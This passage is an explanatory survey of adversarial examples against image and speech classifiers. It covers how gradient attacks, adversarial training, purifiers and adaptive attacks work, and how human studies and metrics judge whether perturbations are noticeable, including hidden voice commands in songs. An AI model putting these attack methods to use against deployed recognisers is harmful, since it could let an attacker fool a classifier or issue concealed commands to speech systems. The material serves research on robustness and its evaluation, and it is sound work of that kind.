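# How noticeable adversarial perturbations become when models are defended

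## Adversarial perturbations, defences and the meanings of "noticeable"

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, a spoken sentence or a song, that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Such examples first drew interest because the alterations could be so small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recall in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the model misclassified some altered photographs that the eye could not tell from the originals.

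Researchers have since proposed many ways of defending models. To fool a defended model, an attacker may have to make larger changes, which a person may be able to see or hear. Some hold that the only changes that still fool a well-defended model are ones that anyone would notice. Whether this is true depends on what "noticeable" means and on how the defence affects the attack.

### Measuring a perturbation

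The original input x is a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. Most of the literature measures the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it grows with both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Dimming a million-pixel photograph by one grey level gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 4, while turning one white pixel black gives 1 on both.

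The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of perturbation the attacker may use in an experiment, measured in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour channel, from 0 to 255. A very common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (0.031), about 3% of the range, so a channel value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls 8/255 the "imperceptible" tier and 64/255, a quarter of the range, the "perceptible" one. These labels refer to the size of the budget, and a norm is only a rough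 stand-in for what people perceive.

### Attacks and defences

To find a harmful δ, an attacker usually follows a gradient. Every classifier has a loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise it. An attack uses this gradient to change the input, whereas training uses gradients to change the model. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step, moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record, changed the label that an image classifier gave. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used many smaller steps and brought the result back within the budget after each one. Random noise of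 the same size does far less damage, because its effects on the model's score mostly cancel out.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, y the correct label, L the loss and S the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the δ in S that maximises the loss for this input and model. The outer minimum is the training, which finds parameters that keep the loss low even under that attack. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted attack can succeed, though in practice the search only approximates the inner maximum. The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbations outside S. Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture perceptual similarity, used the ℓ∞ budget for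 it, and left fuller notions of similarity to later work.

An input transformation filters, compresses or regenerates the input before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels and "quilting", which rebuilds a picture out of patches from clean ones. More recent systems, known as diffusion purifiers, add noise to the picture and then use an image-generating model to remove it. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers mostly weaken the perturbation or smooth it into some other consistent direction, and seldom restore the original picture.

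Any of these defences can look strong against an attacker who does not know about it, but may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Guo and colleagues had reported that their best defence eliminated 60% of strong attacks by an opponent with partial knowledge of the system. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked through the transformations by estimating the gradients that the defence had hidden, and accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Adaptive evaluations by a defence's own designers can also miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, nearly all of which had been evaluated this way.

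Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a vision-language model, a system that reads images and text together, in which JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker took the compression into account, the success rate rose to 53.3%. Compression therefore still protected the model, but much less than it did against an attacker who ignored it.

### Three meanings of "noticeable"

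A perturbation is discriminable if people can detect it when they compare the altered input with the original. It is conspicuous if they notice it without access to the original. It is category-changing if it makes them name a different object or hear different words.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drew similar distinctions when they asked what real attackers need. In one of their cases, someone restreams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copies. Suppose he trims a few pixels from the edge of the frame. A viewer could spot the difference beside the official broadcast, but the stream looks normal on its own, so the change is discriminable but not conspicuous. If he films a television screen instead, everybody can see that something is off, but they still see the same boxers and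 the same knockout. That change is conspicuous without being category-changing. If he neatly redraws the round counter so that a 1 becomes a 7, viewers read a different number and see no sign of tampering, so the edit changes the category without being conspicuous.

Only the last of these is a problem for the restreamer. His viewers are on his side and will put up with an ugly picture as long as they can follow the fight. An attacker who must avoid making bystanders suspicious can't make conspicuous changes, but has little reason to worry about merely discriminable ones, since bystanders rarely have the original to compare against.

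Experiments therefore have to choose which question to ask people. The formal definition in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on human viewers, turns two of these questions into separate tests, and a picture can pass either one and fail the other. First, the label that people most often give must stay the same after the attack. Second, when people rate how modified a picture seems, the average rating for altered pictures must be within a set tolerance of the average for real ones.

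The size of a perturbation also does not determine by itself whether people still see the original category. Lin and colleagues had two annotators sort product photographs into classes, and at a budget of 64/255 the annotators did at least as well on the altered photographs as on the clean ones. In a small human study at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that roughly a tenth of the attack images no longer fitted their original label. The two studies used very different kinds of pictures, and the second attacked CIFAR-10 pictures using a model hardened by adversarial training as the target.

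### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to work through by hand and shows how a defence can change what an attack looks like. The classifier multiplies each pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale image by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For one picture of a cat the total is 2, which is the margin an attacker has to overcome.

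If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker lowers the total most by moving every pixel by exactly ε against the sign of its weight. The total then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the total to the point where the answer changes is therefore the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding ℓ2 distance as the margin divided by ‖w‖₂, the square root of the summed squared weights.

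Suppose the undefended model has 10,000 weights of 0.01, one for each pixel, and the defended model has 100 weights of 0.1 and the rest set to zero.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,000 of 0.01 | 100 of 0.1 |
| ‖w‖₁ | 100 | 10 |
| ‖w‖₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the answer | 2/100 = 0.02 (about 5/255) | 2/10 = 0.2 (51/255) |
| ℓ2 size of that change | 2 | 2 |

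To fool the undefended model, the attacker dims the whole picture by five grey levels, which produces a faint haze. Random noise of that strength would typically shift the total by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker needs. To fool the defended model, the attacker must dim a hundred pixels by 51 levels each, which makes a dark 10-by-10 square if the pixels sit together. The defence has made the model ten times as robust by the ℓ∞ measure but no more robust by the ℓ2 measure. A viewer would probably spot the square on a clear sky but might miss it in gravel, much as one sound can mask another that is close to it in frequency or time.

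The defence in this example is less arbitrary than it looks. An ℓ∞ attacker can move a linear model's output by at most ε‖w‖₁, so training against such an attacker has to shrink ‖w‖₁. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) points out that this favours solutions with many zero weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) observed the effect in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, using medical records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. The linear models they trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and drops many variables.

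The example has two limits. It holds the margin at 2, whereas a model that ignores 99% of the pixels would normally lose some of its margin too. It is also linear, and deep networks are not. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that moderate sparsity in deep networks helped against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which the linear case would not predict. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the direction of a one-step gradient attack than along a random one, contrary to the idea that they behave like linear models near each input. The example still shows that an attack can keep its size in one norm and look entirely different.

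### What a defence may do to an attack

The best outcome for the defender is that the attack fails within the budget. At 8/255 an attacker could lower the undefended model's total by 3.1, which is more than enough to succeed, but could lower the defended model's by only 0.31, which is not. With neural networks, the attack fails on some pictures and succeeds on others. The best CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy, meaning that a standard suite of attacks found nothing that worked within 8/255 for about three in four test pictures. This figure doesn't show what a successful attack on those pictures would look like.

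A defence may also force the attacker to use a larger perturbation of the same kind. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a model for reading handwritten digits that Mądry's group had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The usual noise-like perturbations fooled it 99.9% of the time once each pixel could change by up to 0.8 of the full range, but noise that strong is plain to see. Sharma and Chen prepared the images on undefended models before trying them on the defended one, so an attack adapted to the defended model might have succeeded with smaller changes.

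The same experiment shows that a defence can change the form an attack takes. Sharma and Chen also used a method that keeps the sum of all the changes small but lets individual pixels change by any amount. It succeeded 94.5% of the time with about an eighth of the total change that the noise had needed, although its largest single-pixel change was bigger, at 0.97 on average. They judged the visual distortion to be minimal by looking at the images themselves, without a panel of viewers. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a reason to expect attacks to change form in this way. It proves that, for a simple two-class problem, robustness to small ℓ∞ noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts nearly exclude each other. A slightly shifted picture is easy to tell apart from the original but need not be conspicuous.

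Finally, a defence may only appear to do one of these things. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that harmful perturbations still existed within the budget but following the gradient no longer led to them. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Diffusion purifiers may have the same problem because they are random. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robustness fell to 16.8% once the testers controlled the randomness.

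This last case matters for noticeability because an attack that searches badly tends to return larger perturbations than it needs. A researcher who looks at them may wrongly conclude that the defence forces attackers to make noticeable changes. Athalye and colleagues list some checks that catch this mistake. A larger perturbation budget should make attacks more successful, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed every time.

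## How people and metrics judge altered images and speech

Researchers usually test whether people notice a perturbation by asking them to say whether two items differ, choose between two items, judge a single item, or name what they see or hear. Each design measures a different kind of noticeability and can mislead in a different way.

### Four ways of asking people

In a same-or-different test, people receive a pair of pictures or recordings and say whether they find any difference. The test measures whether people can detect a change when they have both versions to compare. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) used this design for speech. Its 35 participants judged 30 pairs, with no time limit and as many replays as they wanted. In 21 pairs, one of the recordings carried a perturbation, and in the other nine the two recordings were identical.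 The identical pairs help catch people who answer "different" out of suspicion. If listeners called 70% of the altered pairs different but also 60% of the identical pairs, the 70% would be weak evidence that they could hear the attack.

A two-alternative forced choice avoids this problem by asking which of two items was altered. Nobody can answer "neither", so a cautious listener and a suspicious one should score the same if they hear equally well. When the other item is the original, the test again shows whether the change is discriminable. People who notice nothing will still be right half the time, so an undetectable change gives a score of 50% rather than zero. In a simple model where people either spot the change or guess, a score of 75% means they spotted it in half the trials.

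To find out whether a change is conspicuous, the experimenter has to withhold the original. People then see or hear one item and say whether anything seems wrong with it, or rate it on a scale. Some unaltered items must go into the mix, since people find fault with ordinary photographs and recordings too. (MUSHRA, a standard test of audio quality, includes a hidden copy of the original among the versions that listeners rate, for much the same reason.)

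Naming tests show whether an alteration changes what people think they are seeing or hearing. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people heard 20 clean and 20 altered recordings of one-word commands. They chose which of ten words they had heard, then said whether anything sounded abnormal and where they thought the noise came from. Nobody chose the word that the attack was meant to make the machine recognize. The extra questions matter because a listener may name the right word and still find the recording noisy.

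Chance also affects naming tests when people choose from a list. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 listeners per clip first said whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words. Finally, they chose which of eight phrases they believed the clip contained. For five of the six clips, only one or two listeners chose correctly. Blind guessing would have produced about three correct answers per clip, so these listeners showed no sign of understanding the hidden phrase.

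The test setting can make a listening study less reliable, even when its questions are good. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) surveyed 25 friends and colleagues online, using several kinds of question. The survey's audio player displayed each recording's waveform, so participants could have looked for differences as well as listened for them. Experimenters who recruit online also cannot control listeners' hearing or equipment, so *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of imperceptibility calls for a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. Its own online study aimed to show only the weaker claim that the altered recordings sounded plausible.

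Small studies can also miss changes that people sometimes notice. Suppose a panel makes 30 forced choices between two options. By the usual 5% standard, it must get at least 21 right before the researcher can rule out guessing. If people spot the change in one trial out of five and guess on the rest, they will be right 60% of the time on average, and the panel will reach 21 in fewer than one study in five. The other studies would find no significant difference, which a careless author could mistake for evidence that the change is imperceptible.

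In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference in average ratings beyond a preset margin, in either direction. A small or noisy study will usually fail this test, so an attack's designer cannot benefit from running one.

### What SSIM and LPIPS compute

Human studies cost money and take time, so many researchers use a perceptual metric instead. One of the oldest in common use is the structural similarity index, SSIM. It compares two pictures through small windows, scores each window as the product of three factors, and averages the scores:

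luminance = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure = (σₓₓ′ + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and μ′ are the window's average brightness in the original and altered pictures, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows brighten and darken in the same places. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical pictures score 1.

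SSIM can penalize slight noise much more than a uniform change in brightness. If every pixel in a window goes from about 100 to about 110, the luminance factor falls only to about 0.995 and the other two factors stay at 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of five grey levels on a flat patch of sky lowers the contrast factor to about 0.7 with the usual constants. This fits the common experience that noise is noticeable on smooth surfaces. However, engineers originally wanted SSIM to measure the damage that compression does to a picture, and an attacker can damage a picture in other ways.

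LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures using a neural network already trained to classify images. At several layers, it takes the network's internal response to each picture at each position, scales it to a standard length and computes the squared difference between the two responses, giving some components more weight than others. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers, so a score of 0 means no difference. The designers fitted the weights to the choices of people who saw an original patch with two distorted versions and said which version looked closer to it. Unlike SSIM, LPIPS therefore draws directly on human judgement. But because LPIPS is itself a neural network, an attacker can use its gradients to search for changes that it scores too low.

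Both metrics compare an altered picture with its original, so at best they predict whether people can tell the two apart, not whether the change is conspicuous.

### How far image measures depart from people

The case against using norms as a substitute for perception goes back at least to *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018). Earlier work had shown that two images can look alike but be far apart by a norm, for example when one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. The paper argued that images can also be close by a norm without looking alike.

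Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched a standard collection of handwritten digits for unusually close pairs of different digits and found a 7 and a 9 with an ℓ2 distance of only 3.21. Under ℓ2 and two other norms, which count the changed pixels or add up the changes, some examples were closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of themselves. The ℓ∞ norm did better here because at least one pixel differed by nearly the full range between the 7 and the 9. Goodfellow was concerned with whether the correct label stays the same, which is the category-changing sense of "noticeable".

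Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, measured the mismatch between these measures and human perception for changes that people can discern. They had surveyed 32 recent papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms as a proxy for imperceptibility, about half of them because other papers had.

Their experiment rests on a neat piece of reasoning. Suppose a measure d matches human perception. Then all the changes that people only just notice must lie at the same distance from the original by that measure, whatever form they take. For each form of change v, the experimenters find the strength a at which an average person starts to see a difference, and then compute:

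κ(d) = largest d(x + av, x) / smallest d(x + av, x)

A perfect measure gives a κ of 1. Nobody has to choose the right budget, because κ depends only on the ratio of the distances.

Sen and colleagues changed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways each. Eight of the changes were simple patterns that brightened dark values and dimmed bright ones. The smallest pattern changed the red value of one pixel, the largest changed all 268,203 values in the picture, and the rest changed blocks, scattered dots or the animal's eyes. The other two changes were gradient attacks on Inception V3, a standard image classifier. Viewers started with the original and used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the change one step at a time until the picture looked just noticeably different. They had to compare it with the original from memory, but they could step all the way back to see the original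 again.

The analysis included 42 of the 68 people recruited online. The others had failed at least one of four trap trials, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at a set point. The table gives κ for five of the measures and excludes trials in which viewers gave up because they could see no change.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 3-norm (cube root of the summed cubed changes) | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
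| ℓ2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| ℓ2 distance between Inception V3's internal responses | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

Earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one picture's histogram into the other's, did about as badly as SSIM. When Sen and colleagues included the trials in which viewers gave up and set the thresholds from the most sensitive quarter of viewers, the individual figures changed, but the best measures were still far from 1.

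The panda's figures show where such large ratios come from. They imply that the step viewers needed to notice a change to every value in the picture was a little over a quarter of the step they needed for a change to one red value, so they were about four times as sensitive to the widespread change. For steps of equal size, however, the ℓ2 norm rates the widespread change as 518 times as big, because the picture has 268,203 values and the norm grows with the square root of the number changed. SSIM probably suffers for a similar reason. It averages over the whole picture, so an altered pixel hardly changes the score even when somebody can see it.

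Distance between Inception V3's internal responses failed in another way, by exaggerating one of the gradient attacks. On the macaw, viewers first noticed a scatter of red dots at a distance of 1.8, but noticed the attack only at 13.6. This is unsurprising because the attack was built to disturb Inception V3. LPIPS also uses a network's internal responses, at several layers and with weights fitted to human choices. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, and their result does not directly apply to it.

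In their panda image, viewers noticed a one-step gradient attack at a change of only four levels, so an attack can stay well within the usual budget of 8/255 and still be noticed. In their cat image, the experimenters changed a central block of 8 by 12 pixels. Inception V3 classified the cat as a lynx once the change reached 20 levels, but viewers did not notice the change until it reached 35. An attacker could therefore fool the model unnoticed while exceeding the budget several times over. Adversarial training within 8/255 would not have prepared a model for that block, which resembles the dark square in the previous section's worked example.

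The large κ values come from dividing the largest distance by the smallest, so they depend only on the two most extreme patterns, and two ordinary attacks may differ much less. However, the experimenters tested only ten patterns, so they can only underestimate the true worst case. The study covers just three pictures. Its viewers had seen the original, so the thresholds probably overstate how much a casual viewer would notice.

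### Ratings of pictures made against a defended model

SCOOTER more closely reflects the passer-by's situation. Fazlija and colleagues showed people one picture at a time and asked them to rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could pick out obviously edited pictures. The 346 who completed the study each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, and answered six attention checks. They did not necessarily see both the real and the altered version of the same photograph.

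For the first attack, the experimenters invited 128 people and could use the answers of 74 after screening. Seventeen failed the colour test, though all had said they were not colour-blind. Several of the attacks work by changing colours, so including these participants would have made those attacks look subtler than they are.

All the altered pictures had fooled the same model, a version of the common ResNet-50 image classifier hardened by adversarial training. This model was chosen because ordinary norm-bounded perturbations work poorly on it, so an attack has to exceed the standard budgets. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models, the type of image generator that some purifiers also use.

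| Attack | Type | Success against the model | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap | GPT-4o correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90% |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29% |
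| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61% |

Fazlija and colleagues set the equivalence margin at 0.2 points either way, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups of 50 participants drawn repeatedly from the first three experiments. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the subtlest, AdvPP, left a gap more than five times the margin.

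The attacks left different visible flaws. SemAdv tended to give images a greyish cast, cAdv added patches of colour, and NCF spread strong, unlikely colours across the whole scene. DiffAttack altered edges in the background, which often left textures too smooth or lettering garbled. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed the background. ACA produced a new picture that only loosely resembled the original.

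AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs, whose average rating fell from around 1 to about 0.6 and 0.7. Participants in these two experiments took around 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. If the experiments had not included real photographs, the experimenters would have missed this loss of confidence and overestimated how noticeable these two attacks were.

The results offer some support for the claim that defences force attackers to make more noticeable changes. NCF fooled the hardened model most often and was the easiest to spot, while AdvPP fooled it least often and was the hardest to spot. The other four attacks fit this pattern less closely, and six attacks are too few to establish a trend. More importantly, the study included no undefended model, so it can't show how much of the visible damage the defence caused. NCF and cAdv did look worse than in the papers that introduced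 them. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attacks' designers may have chosen flattering samples, or that fooling the hardened model may have required cruder changes.

The participants had also read about common kinds of editing and knew that their task was to find it, whereas someone scrolling past a picture has no such warning. Because the participants rated signs of modification without naming the object, their ratings do not show how often an attack also changed the category.

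### Automatic judges of altered pictures

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could replace SCOOTER's human participants, giving it much the same instructions and one picture at a time. Rating a full set of 2,966 pictures would cost about $5, compared with roughly $293 for a human study.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively. For four of the attacks, it rated about 90% or more of the altered pictures negatively, but the figure was only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. On average, it rated the AdvPP pictures as more likely real than not, while people leaned the other way. It could therefore substitute for people on the obvious attacks but not on the subtle ones, for which a designer would most want reliable ratings. Newer models may do better, but their ratings would also need to be compared with people's.

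Standard quality metrics did worse at matching human judgments. The Fréchet distance, often used to evaluate image generators, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. NCF, the attack people found easiest to spot, did best on this metric and on three of the study's six others, and it clearly led the combined ranking. AdvPP and ACA, which people found hardest to spot, came last.

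Part of that reversal may be an artefact of sample size. Estimates of the Fréchet distance are too high when one of the image sets is small, and only successful attacks produced images to measure, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. Even so, a designer who relied on these scores would have picked the most conspicuous of the six attacks.

### Measuring distortion in speech

Speech researchers usually state the size of a perturbation in decibels. A common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the original with that of the perturbation:

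SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²)

A lower signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a louder perturbation relative to the original recording. At an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the original's energy, and at 10 dB it has a tenth. The SNR is calculated from the ℓ2 norm, which sums over the whole recording, so it doesn't reflect when the perturbation occurs or at what frequencies.

Speech has perceptual metrics too. *FoolHD* (2020) scored its attacks with PESQ, an established formula for estimating speech quality, and with a trained network similar in purpose to LPIPS. The network learned from people's judgements of how similar pairs of recordings sounded. The metric adds up the differences between the network's responses to the original and the altered recording. Identical files score 0, and a recording paired with random noise scores about 5.

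*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) tested the conventional decibel measure on people. This measure compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. Earlier work treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable, which limits the perturbation's peak to about 2.5% of the recording's. In the study, 36 listeners evaluated the altered recordings on several factors, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on SoS-VO, a site for security researchers.

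That convention turned out to be a poor guide. On their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo and Santana report that people could easily detect perturbations even at low levels of distortion by this measure. The page also lists four examples scored in two ways:

| Conventional measure | Vadillo and Santana's measure |
|---|---|
| −25 dB | −9 dB |
| −30 dB | −13 dB |
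| −32 dB | −7 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB |

The two measures differ on the order of the four examples as well as on size. The example at −32 dB, the conventional limit, scores worst on the new measure, and the one at −30 dB scores best.

The new measure gives weight to the parts of a recording where people are most likely to detect a perturbation. A loud vowel may mask a faint hiss completely, but the same hiss can be easy to hear in the pause that follows. Looking only at the two loudest points misses this difference. Vadillo said in the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai* that different types of audio would probably need different metrics.

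### How the question changes what people seem to hear

Metrics can give a wrong estimate of what people perceive, and so can asking people a badly chosen question. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) studied recordings that a machine recognises as spoken commands but people reportedly hear as meaningless noise. An earlier team had made such clips for CMU Sphinx, an older speech recogniser. That team asked people to write down the messages and, when nobody could, concluded that people could not understand the clips.

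Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the same method and confirmed the result. Listeners who heard each clip once transcribed 0.6% of them correctly, and listeners with unlimited replays got none right. The figures for ordinary synthetic speech were 97% and 99%. The two psychologists then ran five experiments, recruiting 100 people for each, in which participants chose between two answers instead of transcribing.

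| Task | Correct answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the message after one hearing | 0.6% | near 0% |
| Say which of two clips contains English, when the other is the same clip backwards | 70.6% | 50% |
| Say whether a single clip contains English | 62.2% | 50% |
| Choose the word that completes a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 50% |
| Choose it after only one hearing, with the options shown afterwards | 69.8% | 50% |
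| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 50% |

The sums provide the strongest evidence that people understood the content. A listener who misses one word of "six minus two" can't work out the answer. Someone who caught only "minus" might still do better than chance by favouring the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the trials where that strategy would give the wrong answer. Listeners answered 67.8% of those trials correctly.

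If listeners either knew the answer to a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6% implies that they knew it about 29% of the time, so these scores don't mean that people understood two-thirds of the messages. The phrases were also well-known sayings, and for the sentence-completion task Lepori and Firestone used the 20 that listeners had found easiest to recognise as speech. They acknowledge that in the two tasks about whether a clip contains English, listeners may be able to identify a reversed clip without hearing any words, because natural sounds start sharply and fade slowly.

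Which result matters depends on the situation. A phone's owner who can't transcribe a noise may still catch "nine-one-one", and Lepori and Firestone point out that this could be enough to warn them. But a person in a kitchen doesn't know that a message is coming and has no pair of answers to choose from. Forced-choice tests measure how much information about the message reaches a listener. To learn whether an unprepared bystander would react, a researcher would do better to play a single clip without warning and ask what the person noticed.

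### Noise that listeners notice but do not understand

A listening study of commands hidden in songs shows that noticing an alteration can be very different from understanding the command. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced ZQ-Attack, which adds a perturbation to a song so that a speech recogniser transcribes the song as a command. They played 38 people ten ordinary songs and ten altered songs from each of three attacks. Listeners labelled each recording as normal, noisy, or containing background speech. Those who reported speech wrote down the words, then listened again and made a second attempt.

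Listeners usually noticed the perturbation in ZQ-Attack recordings but rarely recognised the command. When the recordings were played through a laptop's speakers, listeners judged them normal 13.16% of the time, noisy 71.58% of the time and a recording with speech 15.26% of the time. They judged the unaltered songs normal 92.63% of the time, so they did not generally hear noise in music. They recognised only 3.68% of the commands, even with the second try.

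When the same people listened through noise-cancelling headphones, they reported speech in 46.32% of judgements and recognised 22.63% of the commands. Better equipment probably explains much of the rise, but everyone used the speakers first, so familiarity with the recordings may have helped too.

SNR may be a poor guide to how well listeners understand an attack's commands. In Fang and colleagues' tests on online speech services, the two rival attacks, Occam and KENKU, averaged almost the same SNR, at 12.54 dB and 12.72 dB respectively. When the commands were played through speakers, listeners recognised 35.79% of Occam's and 63.68% of KENKU's, although KENKU's perturbations were, if anything, slightly quieter. ZQ-Attack's perturbations were quieter still, averaging 21.91 dB on the same services, and were also harder to understand.

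Fang and colleagues also tested ZQ-Attack against four defences, including smoothing the sound wave and discarding high frequencies, and nearly all of the commands still got through. They did not repeat the listening test for these trials. Because the attack hardly needed to change, the study does not show how a more effective defence would alter what people hear.

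## Adversarially trained image classifiers and changes that alter what people see

Large adversarial perturbations often don't look like noise when the model has been adversarially trained. According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), attacks on ordinary models produce noisy copies of the original picture, while attacks on adversarially trained models tend to bring out striking features of the class the model wrongly predicts. A dog pushed towards "bird" might acquire something like a beak. If people also see a bird, the perturbation is category-changing. The review noted that nobody had yet studied such perturbations in depth for robust models.

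### Why attacks on these models can resemble objects

The usual explanation comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues. They distinguished robust features, which still predict the label after an attacker makes small changes, from non-robust features, which predict it well on ordinary data but can be made to predict the wrong label by a tiny perturbation. They illustrated the difference with artificial data in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a list of numbers. The first number equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is random, with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is very small.

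With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, one weak number alone gives the right label about 52% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is right more than 99% of the time, because averaging shrinks the random variation to 0.01, a quarter of the signal. Standard training therefore favours the average over the first number. If an ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak number by 0.08 against the label, each one's typical value moves from 0.04 on the right side of zero to 0.04 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls below 1%. Nobody could spot the shift in any single number, because each varies by about 1 anyway. The undefended model in the first section's worked example, which pooled 10,000 tiny weights, had the same weakness.

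Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarially training a standard type of linear classifier produces a model with 95% accuracy, with or without an attacker, for any budget below 1. The first number alone gives the same accuracy. To fool a model that relies on that number, the attacker has to change it by at least 1. This is more than twelve times the earlier shift, and anyone reading the list could see it. The protection lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. With these data, any classifier that gets 99% right without an attacker gets at most 19% right under the attack.

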